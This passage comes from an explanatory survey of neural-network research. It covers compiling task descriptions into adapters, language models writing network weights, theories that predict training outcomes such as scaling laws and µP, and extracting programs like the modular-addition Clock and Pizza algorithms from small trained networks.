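That learning used FuzzyBench, a set of 10 million examples that Zhang and colleagues generated with GPT-5.2. They set aside a tenth of the descriptions for testing and removed test examples for which GPT-5-mini gave a different answer. The table compares the system with prompting the bare interpreter and with prompting Qwen3-32B, a model over 50 times larger. The last four rows are public text-classification datasets. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SMS, which uses F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

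| Test | Program-as-Weights | Interpreter alone | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzyBench | 73.8 | 9.8 | 68.7 |
| 1,618 descriptions from users | 50.7 | – | 51.9 |
| YouTube | 90.4 | 52.8 | 93.6 |
| SMS | 80.8 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Yelp | 95.8 | 89.6 | 98.1 |
| IMDB | 90.6 | 66.9 | 94.6 |

The adapter clearly makes the small model far more useful, but the evidence that the adapted model matches one 50 times larger is weaker. The adapted model beats Qwen3-32B only on the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, where the test descriptions came from the same process as the training data. Another model that fits on a local machine, gpt-oss-20B, scored 85.5 on FuzzyBench with no adapter.

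A test on 100 sampled descriptions, with four cases each, gives better evidence that these functions are hard to write as code. Generated Python failed all four cases for 33 of the descriptions. Program-as-Weights got 63.6 per cent of the cases for those 33 right.

Producing an adapter takes 2.33 seconds on the team's server. The gradient descent happened earlier, when the second model was trained on FuzzyBench. As with the coding agents, that one training run can serve many tasks. But the system works well only on descriptions that resemble the data from that run.

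#### Compile by Training

The same group soon reintroduced a training run in *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026). The method starts from the adapter that Program-as-Weights produces. Larger "teacher" models then write thousands of examples of the function the user described, so the user doesn't have to supply data. Gradient descent adjusts the adapter to fit these examples, taking 100 training steps in the public version.

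Deng and colleagues tested this on FuzzyBench-Hard, which consists of descriptions for which the faster system produced no exact matches. The average score rose from 22.4 to 83.6 per cent, and the time to build a function rose from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer was correct in substance, so the faster system could score above zero without any exact matches. These judgements matched the researchers' own in 97.7 per cent of 128 cases.

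The improvement may be overstated. Choosing descriptions on which one system failed makes almost any alternative look better. GPT-5.5 was also one of the teachers in the best mixture, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. Still, these effects probably don't explain all of the 61-point rise. One forward pass of a generator evidently misses a lot that a minute of training on the particular task can supply.

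### Language models that write weights directly

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, could write the weights of a working neural network in a single reply, without running any code. They called this weight-space programming. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the main experiments over three days in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

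One task used a miniature version of Breakout and a network of 20,486 weights. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with the original 517. They did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, so Astra can't simply have recalled a published network. The MIT team's trained network scored 25, but Goworek and colleagues think that baseline was weak, because a well-tuned network has reached 679 in a roughly similar set-up.

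The networks look like compiled programs. The network that the MIT team described has 815 non-zero weights, and its first layer calculates where the ball will land, much as Weng's Python policy does. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested also scored higher when it wrote its strategy as Python. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that further training damages such networks, with one standard reinforcement-learning update destroying most of a written network's success.

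The method is reliable when an exact rule exists. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 new specifications, including check-digit schemes, invented calendars and tax schedules, to Claude Opus 5.5. For each one, the model wrote a short Python program that sets every weight, with no data and no chance to run the network. The researchers proved that 25 of the first attempts were exactly correct on every valid input. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents at every whole dollar. Like the compiled parity networks, a network written this way can also handle cases missing from the training data, such as dates in a century with no examples.

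A language model can also write weights that don't encode a program. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked strong models to teach a weaker one a task from examples. Usually the strong model measured how the examples in a prompt shifted the weaker model's residual stream, then wrote that shift into the weaker model's weights. The weaker model could then do the task with no examples in its prompt. When the strong models had only the given examples, only the strongest of the four did about as well as fine-tuning. The method relies on an ability the weaker model already had from training.

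Goworek and colleagues also tried a task with no known program, classifying handwritten digits. Astra had to write the network from general knowledge of how digits look, without access to any images. Its networks averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy, far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit, which takes only a formula applied to the training data, reached 82.0 per cent. A trained network with the same architecture as Astra's reached 96.7 per cent.

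## Predicting the outcome of training from first principles

Training produced better image classifiers than either the formulas or the weights that Astra wrote, so it would be useful to know what training will produce before running it. A first-principles prediction calculates this from the architecture, data, objective, learning rule and starting weights, which together define a training run. Training also calculates the outcome from these inputs, so a prediction is only useful if it takes much less work.

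"The outcome" can mean at least four things:

| Target | Example for a network that labels photographs |
|---|---|
| Average error | It mislabels 4 per cent of new photographs |
| Internal representations | Cats and dogs produce similar vectors in a middle layer |
| Individual weights | The 5,000th weight is 0.31 |
| Behaviour on a given input | It labels one particular photograph "fox" |

For the one-weight network, the formula $w = 2 - 2(\tfrac{1}{2})^t$ gives all four, since the weight determines everything else. Larger networks can match on one of the four and differ on another. Two networks can both mislabel 4 per cent of photographs but fail on different ones. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. Someone who could predict every weight could find out the rest by running the network, whereas a huge number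 of different networks share the same average error.

### An exactly solvable network

The simplest network with two layers has the output $w_2 w_1 x$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found a formula for how such a network changes during training. Suppose the squares of the training inputs add up to 1. The loss is then lowest when the product $a = w_1 w_2$ equals $s = \sum_i x_i y_i$, which measures how strongly the right answers go with the inputs. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

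$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s - a), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s - a)$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. If the weights start equal they stay equal, so $w_1^2 = w_2^2 = a$. The rate of change of the product is then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = w_2\frac{dw_1}{dt} + w_1\frac{dw_2}{dt} = (w_2^2 + w_1^2)(s-a) = 2a(s-a)$$

Starting from $a_0$, the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

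The table follows two networks that both start at $a_0 = 0.001$:

| Time | $a$ when $s = 1$ | $a$ when $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 2.946 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 3.000 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 3.000 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 3.000 |

Both columns trace an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both weights start at only about 0.03. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until $a$ gets close to $s$ and there is little error left to correct. (The one-weight network has no such delay, and makes its biggest change on the first step.)

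Setting $a = s/2$ gives the half-way time:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

This is about 3.45 for $s = 1$ and 1.33 for $s = 3$, so the network learns a strong relationship sooner than a weak one.

#### Several patterns at once

With many inputs and outputs, each layer's weights form a matrix. Saxe and colleagues show that the same equation applies if the network has no non-linear functions, the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the patterns in the data. Training then depends on the data only through a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. The network learns each pattern along its own S-curve, independently of the others.

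For example, suppose a network has to learn which of three properties two animals have:

| | Canary | Salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 |

This table splits into a pattern for what the animals have in common, with a strength of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and a pattern for how they differ, with a strength of 1. Starting from 0.001, their half-way times are 2.15 and 3.45. A network that had learned only the first pattern would output 1 for "grows" and 0.5 for both "flies" and "swims", whichever animal it was given. The theory predicts this mistake and roughly when training will correct it.

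Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching family tree. Networks with small random starting weights roughly followed the predicted curves, although competition between patterns delayed learning somewhat. A network with a non-linear function between its layers behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

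A network without non-linear functions can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it can't do most of what people use neural networks for. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that even two-layer networks generally have no exact solution of this kind. The known solution relies on squared error, uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights, but language models usually train on a different loss.

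### Word vectors

The theory now also covers word2vec, an algorithm that people have used on real text. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced it in 2013. It gives each word a vector, and training makes the vectors of two words more alike if the words often occur near each other. The vectors can complete analogies, because the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

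Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, made two changes to word2vec. They replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors, and adjusted its settings so that every pair of words counts equally. Training then looks for vectors whose inner products come as close as possible to the entries of this table:

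$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

$P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together. Suppose two words each have a frequency of 1 in 100. By chance, they would occur together 1 time in 10,000. If they occur together 3 times in 10,000, their entry is $(3-1)/\tfrac{1}{2}(3+1) = 1$. Words that occur together only as often as chance predicts get 0.

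Like the table of animals, $M$ splits into patterns of different strengths, and the network learns them one at a time along S-curves, strongest first. A network with 200 numbers per word ends up with the 200 strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues trained a network on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography, while much later ones, such as the hundredth, had no obvious meaning.

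One can also compute the final vectors directly from $M$, without gradient descent. Building the table and splitting it into patterns took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

| Method | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified version, trained | 65.1% |
| Simplified version, calculated from $M$ | 66.3% |
| Best earlier calculation from word counts | 50.6% |

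This is good evidence that the calculation captures most of what word2vec learns. Karkada and colleagues also compared the internal patterns directly and found a close match. That match matters more here than the similar scores, because two models could score the same for different reasons.

The theory predicts which words have similar vectors but not the numbers in any vector, because rotating all the word vectors together leaves every inner product, and so the loss, unchanged. The derivation for random starting weights also has a step that Karkada and colleagues expect to be provable but haven't proved. If different pairs of words count towards the loss by arbitrary amounts, nobody knows which vectors training will find. The theory works for word2vec partly because word2vec's recommended settings count every pair almost equally.

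### Settings that carry over to larger networks

Theory has most clearly helped in practice with a more modest problem, choosing hyperparameters such as the step size. The best step size for a small network is often wrong for a large one, and developers can't afford to try many step sizes on a network that costs millions of dollars to train. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best step size changed by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width rose from 256 to 8,192 units per layer.

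The paper explains this with a small example. Take a network with one input, $n$ hidden units and one output, and no non-linear function. Its output is $x\sum_i v_i u_i$, where the first-layer weights $u_i$ start at around 1 and the second-layer weights $v_i$ at around $1/\sqrt{n}$, as is standard. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 adds $\theta u_i$ to each $v_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. This changes the output by

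$$\theta x \sum_i u_i^2 \approx \theta x n$$

With 100 units the change is about $100\,\theta x$, and with 10,000 units it is about $10{,}000\,\theta x$. A step that works for the narrow network is therefore far too large for the wide one.

Dividing every step size by $n$ would stop the output from blowing up, but the first layer would then contribute only about $\theta x/n$ to the change. In a very wide network, that layer would hardly learn anything. The neural tangent kernel describes this situation, in which the features stay as they started.

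The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, starts each $v_i$ at around $1/n$, divides the second layer's step size by $n$, and multiplies the first layer's step size by $n$. Updating the second layer then changes the output by $\tfrac{1}{n}\theta x\sum_i u_i^2 \approx \theta x$, and updating the first changes it by $n\theta x \sum_i v_i^2 \approx \theta x$. Neither change depends on the width, so the best step size should stay about the same as the network gets wider.

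In experiments, the training settings that worked best for a small network also worked well for a large one, so a developer can tune the small network and copy its settings to the large one. *Tensor Programs V* reports tuning a model with 40 million weights and using its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the pre-training.

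The method covers step sizes and the sizes of starting weights, but not settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. The mathematical argument covers changes in width, while the evidence for changes in depth, batch size and length of training is experimental. Simon and colleagues add that the argument concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths used in practice.

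Gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of the loss. In the one-weight network, the slope is $5(w-2)$, so the curvature is 5 and the limit is $2/5 = 0.4$, the step size at which the weight bounced between 0 and 4 forever. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that larger networks approach this limit by themselves when each step uses the whole dataset. The curvature in the most sharply curved direction rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the step size, then hovers there. Theorists can explain the hovering fairly well, but they have no quantitative explanation of the rise for realistic networks.

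None of this predicts any of the four targets. µP predicts that a good setting for a small network will also be good for a large one, but someone still has to find that setting by experiment and then train the large network to see what it does.

### Scaling laws

Average error is the target that developers already forecast routinely, using scaling laws. For a given type of network, the loss after training on $P$ tokens usually follows a power law:

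$$L(P) = L_\infty + A\,P^{-\alpha}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Similar laws hold for the number of weights and the amount of computation. Fitting the constants to smaller runs doesn't explain why the curve has this shape or why $\alpha$ has the value it does.

Halving the part of the loss that data can remove takes about 42 times as much data if the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.185, and about 136 times as much if it is 0.141.

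Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate $\alpha$ from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart. The second is how much easier it gets to predict the next token as the context gets longer. Their argument has four steps:

1. The correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.
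2. A sample of $P$ tokens contains random noise of about $1/\sqrt{P}$ in its measured correlations. A network can't learn from a correlation weaker than the noise, so the longest useful context is proportional to $P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. With $n$ tokens of context, the lowest possible loss is above $L_\infty$ by an amount that falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.
4. Putting the longest useful context into step 3 gives a loss that falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$, so $\alpha = \gamma/(2\beta)$.

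For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, $\beta = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.325$. With these values, a hundred times more data makes the useful context about 14 times longer, which reduces the removable loss to 43 per cent of what it was.

To test the formula, the team trained transformers on TinyStories and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They fitted exponents to the measured losses and checked whether the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped the predicted range:

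| Data | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted $\alpha$ | Overlap with the measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | Yes, for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | Yes, for fits to all 8 points |

The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data. When rescaled by the two measured exponents, the curves for different context lengths nearly coincided. I find this more convincing than the match in $\alpha$, because it required many curves to line up rather than one slope to match.

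The prediction still requires training at least one good model on the same text, because of how the team measured $\gamma$. There are far too many possible long contexts to count how often each occurs, so the team trained language models and measured how their loss fell as the context got longer. The prediction isn't circular, because $\gamma$ comes from varying the context length with the data fixed, while $\alpha$ describes what happens when the data grow. Different kinds of language model also gave similar values of $\gamma$, which suggests that it is a property of the text.

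The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its useful range. Cagnetta and colleagues found evidence for this in their transformers but expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. The useful contexts in their tests were only a few tens of tokens long, and nobody has checked the formula on leading models' training sets, which contain trillions of tokens. For WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the team used only the first. The formula gives $\alpha$ but not $A$ or $L_\infty$, so it can't predict the loss itself.

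Other theories also produce power laws. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues attributed them to a network learning many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. In 2025, Frederik Kunstner and Francis Bach derived exponents for a linear model that predicts each word from only the previous one. In 2026, Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues reported that power laws appear even when training on artificial data with no power-law structure, such as random walks on a network of points. This suggests that power laws have more than one cause, though it doesn't refute the explanation for text. Getting the curve's general shape right is therefore weak evidence for any theory, and predicting exponents on new datasets would be a much better test.

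### The case for a theory of training

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to the physics of gases, where a short law relates pressure, volume and temperature without anyone tracking every molecule. They want a similar theory of aggregate quantities such as loss, and describe tracking individual weights in practical networks as "all but hopeless".

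The case for predicting training from first principles rests on solvable networks, scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, and evidence that different networks often learn similar things. For instance, two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If many systems behave alike, their behaviour probably depends on what they have in common, which should be simpler to describe than any one of them.

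Simon and colleagues answer five objections. One is that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and inexpensive, and that many more researchers now work on the problem. These are reasons to give earlier failures little weight, but they aren't evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

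Another objection is that the systems that theorists understand are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory of language models would take a long time, but they say theories of parts of the process are already useful, citing µP among other examples. *Quick Paper Review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, disputes how useful they are. It argues that the field has mostly explained things people already knew, with µP the one notable exception, and that even µP could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. The reviewer also reports hearing from engineers that academic theory of this kind hasn't helped them with language models.

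The toy-model point is partly right, since the example with $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives most of the idea in a few lines. But the developers of µP found the result through a long theoretical programme, and results often look simple only after someone has found them. The engineers' reports are second-hand, so they are weak evidence. The complaint about explaining known facts is harder to answer. Cagnetta and colleagues published their predicted exponents together with the measured ones. Publishing the predicted exponent for a new dataset before anyone trains on it would be a stronger test.

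A third objection is that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to capture what models do, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They think all three are necessary. The reviewer replies that this is a large concession, because learning mechanics offers no way to find the algorithm in a particular network or to audit it. I agree with the reviewer, but this limits the theory's uses and doesn't show that it will fail.

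Simon and colleagues want a theory of both learning and data, while some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead of learning. In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, one reader argued that theorists now understand learning well enough that their failure to explain leading language models shows the missing complexity must lie in the data. The reviewer pointed out that researchers had known since 2016 that networks can memorise random labels, so any account of why they succeed on real data already had to mention the data. But the learning method also matters, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. The reviewer also questioned whether a satisfying explanation has to exist.

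The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people and AI systems to make the important advances together, and argue that humans will need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI. The reviewer found this their weakest reply. The reply gives a reason to want a readable theory, whoever discovers it, but it doesn't show that people need to start working on one now.

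### Natural data

The word2vec calculation starts from a table of 100 million entries, which Karkada and colleagues had to measure from Wikipedia because nobody has a formula that generates such a table. Pairs of words are still manageable, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ possible sequences of three words and $10^{40}$ of ten, and a transformer can use much longer sequences.

A prediction may not need all of this. Simon and colleagues think networks often learn from a small set of statistics, and they list finding those statistics as an open problem. Some regularities are common to many kinds of data. Word frequencies follow similar power laws in many languages, and images and sounds share patterns across large and small scales. Two exponents may be enough to predict how fast average error falls, at least on the two small datasets that Cagnetta and colleagues studied. Researchers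 can't yet make this prediction from theory for large language models, so developers still have to fit scaling laws to get numbers.

Summary statistics are much less useful for predicting a model's behaviour on a given input. Whether a language model can correctly say when a particular university opened depends largely on whether its training data included that fact, and how often. A forecaster would have to search the training documents for it. For questions that combine many facts, the forecast could take nearly as much work as training the model.

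### Random starting weights

Developers usually draw the starting weights at random, using a number called a seed to fix the draw. The seed can change the finished weights completely, even in the two-weight network. With $s = 1$, starting weights of 0.03 and −0.02 both end up near 1, while starting weights of 0.02 and −0.03 both end up near −1. This happens because $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant during training with very small steps, so the weight that starts further from zero keeps its sign and the other must take the same sign. Both networks return their input unchanged, despite their different weights.

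Knowing the seed removes this uncertainty in principle, because the seed determines the starting weights that the prediction needs. But someone would still have to follow the effects of millions of random numbers, and nobody knows a faster way to do that than running the training. Theory therefore predicts individual weights only in very simple networks.

Sometimes the seed also affects whether training works at all, as it did for an early version of Zarechnev's small adder. A theory that ignored the seed could at best give the probability of success.

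Internal representations seem to depend less on the seed than individual weights do. Simon and colleagues cite many experiments in which separately trained networks developed similar representations, with more similarity in larger and better networks. But how similar they appear depends on the method of comparison, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Theorists can explain one regularity in ordinary image classifiers. By the end of training, images with the same label have nearly the same vector in the last hidden layer, and the average vectors for different labels are equally far apart. This arrangement minimises a common loss function combined with a small penalty on large weights. The explanation doesn't cover what the earlier layers detect, such as ears or whiskers. Outside linear networks and word2vec-like models, theory describes representations only in broad outline.

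Researchers mostly cannot predict from first principles how a realistic network will behave on a given input, though image generators are a partial exception. Several groups have made accurate quantitative predictions about image generators by assuming that the networks work mainly from local patches of an image and adapt to its geometry. The only general way to find out how a language model will answer a question is still to train it and ask.

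## Extracting complete programs from small trained networks

Running a trained network shows what it does on one input at a time. Researchers can also inspect its weights and try to recover an explicit program that does what the network does on every input. This is called extraction. A good extraction gives the same outputs as the network and reaches them by the same internal steps. Its faithfulness is how closely it does both.

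Distillation looks similar to extracting a program but is easier. It trains a new model to copy the outputs of an old one. The new model may be readable, such as a short list of rules, but distillation doesn't examine how the old model works, so the two may reach the same answers in different ways.

Circuit discovery finds the parts of a network that matter for some behaviour and discards the rest, which leaves a kind of wiring diagram. The diagram doesn't explain what each part computes, and it may hold only for one input format. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of copying a list. The next item to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit has to connect the output to every position separately, and a longer list needs a new circuit, whereas a program can use one line to find the next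 item in a list of any length.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Extraction began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, as their memory. A finite automaton is a simple program that also reads one item at a time, but its memory is just which of a fixed number of states it is in. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. An automaton for parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and changes state whenever it reads a 1.

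In the early 1990s, C. Lee Giles and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to recognise simple sets of strings and then extracted automata from the networks. They divided the possible hidden states into boxes, ran each network on many strings, and recorded which box followed which. Suppose a parity network's hidden state is a single number near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number. Two boxes are then enough, and the record of moves between them is the parity automaton.

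Large boxes can merge states that the network treats differently, while small ones produce an enormous table. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, who later designed RASP, published a method that refines the boxes as it goes. It proposes an automaton, looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and uses that string to refine either the automaton or the boxes, whichever was too coarse. The search sometimes found strings that were misclassified by networks that had passed every ordinary test.

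### Modular addition

Transformers don't have a single hidden state that moves from box to box, so researchers had to look for other kinds of structure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out by hand how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, which means finding the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by a fixed number $p$. Hours on a clock add this way with $p = 12$, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

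The network works rather like a clock. It places the numbers around a circle, adds their angles and finds the answer whose angle fits best. With $p = 5$, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the position of 2. This is the correct answer because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

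The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It uses two identities from trigonometry instead, where $w$ is the size of one step:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The attention and per-position layers approximate these products. The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score:

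$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This last step needs no further multiplication of variables, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each candidate and can be part of the weights. For 3 + 4, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Nanda and colleagues used $p = 113$, which makes one step only about 3.2 degrees. The candidates next to the right answer would then score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's 1. The network avoids this by using five circles at once, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. A candidate that is too high by one scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2 if the circles count equally.

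#### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the angles to produce its answers by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect. Of the 512 units in the per-position layer, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and changed no answers. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five circles lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the network's predictions worse.

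This is strong evidence about the internal steps as well as the answers. The match isn't perfect, since a weighted sum of the five scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, and 79 units fit their formulas less well. The extraction explains why a network trained on 30 per cent of the pairs gets the others right. It isn't needed to check the answers, because a computer can test all 12,769 possible pairs.

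Knowing the algorithm also helped explain a puzzling feature of training. The network quickly memorised its training pairs, but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could measure how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five circles. The circles had been developing since about pass 1,400, but accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. However, these measurements did not let the team predict when the jump would come.

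#### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm later became known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that some networks trained on the same task use another method, which takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. With $p = 5$, three pairs have a remainder of 2, ignoring their order:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
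|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72°, 72° | 72° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0°, 144° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 216°, 288° | 252° | 0.81 |

The directions 72° and 252° are opposite, so all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every remainder has its own line, and together the lines cut the circle like a pizza. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

This is hard when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. A second circle with steps of 144 degrees instead of 72 helps, because the midpoint of 0 and 2 is then 0.81 from the centre instead of 0.31.

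A network's output scores can reveal which method it uses, but its answers alone can't, because both methods can answer every question correctly. In a Clock network, the scores depend on the sum of the two numbers, while in a Pizza network they also depend on how far apart the numbers are. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with fixed, uniform attention used the Pizza method and those with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock method, though some networks used a mixture of methods.

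Both methods place numbers on several circles and combine the evidence, but they differ in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the known solutions. Predicting how the network will react to a small change in its weights still requires the details.

Other tasks have the same ambiguity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* examines the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Sun and Toneva then compared the networks using a score based on their internal vectors, where 1 means indistinguishable.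 The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing internal vectors can therefore distinguish algorithms that a test of the answers could not.

#### Choosing the right variables

An extraction can also fail because researchers look for the wrong variables. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use every possible circle, instead of a few, because researchers placed the numbers around the circle in their usual order. This had made multiplication seem to need a much messier algorithm than addition.

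When $p = 5$, each number from 1 to 4 is the remainder when a power of 2 is divided by 5: $2^0 = 1$, $2^1 = 2$, $2^2 = 4$, and $2^3 = 8$, which leaves 3. Multiplying two numbers therefore means adding their exponents. For $3 \times 4$, the exponents 3 and 2 add up to 5. The remainders repeat every four powers, so an exponent of 5 is the same as 1, and the answer is 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network again uses only a few circles, so it had learned to turn multiplication into addition.

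The weights looked disorganised until someone found the right order. Failing to extract a simple algorithm from a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none, just as failing to compress a string is weak evidence that no short program produces it.

### From recurrent networks to Python

Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work on a single task. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the whole process. Their system, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on examples and turns it into Python code in four steps:

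1. Train networks of various sizes and keep the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify the weights without changing the outputs, for example by rounding values that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into lookup tables.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables.

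The third step relies on the clusters forming a regular pattern. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Each value equals $1.5n + 0.2$ for some integer $n$, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which is the right number for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and chose the one that led to the shortest program. With clearer variable names, the core of that program is:

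```
output = carry ^ c ^ d
carry  = (carry + c + d > 1)
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the program starts with two 1s, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. It then has a 1, a 0 and the carry, so it again outputs 0 and carries 1. The final carry becomes the leftmost digit, giving 100, or 4. The network learned this method, which is also the one taught in school, without being given it.

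Michaud and colleagues also proved, with some manual work, that this Python program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only where the network and the program agree.

#### Which tasks worked

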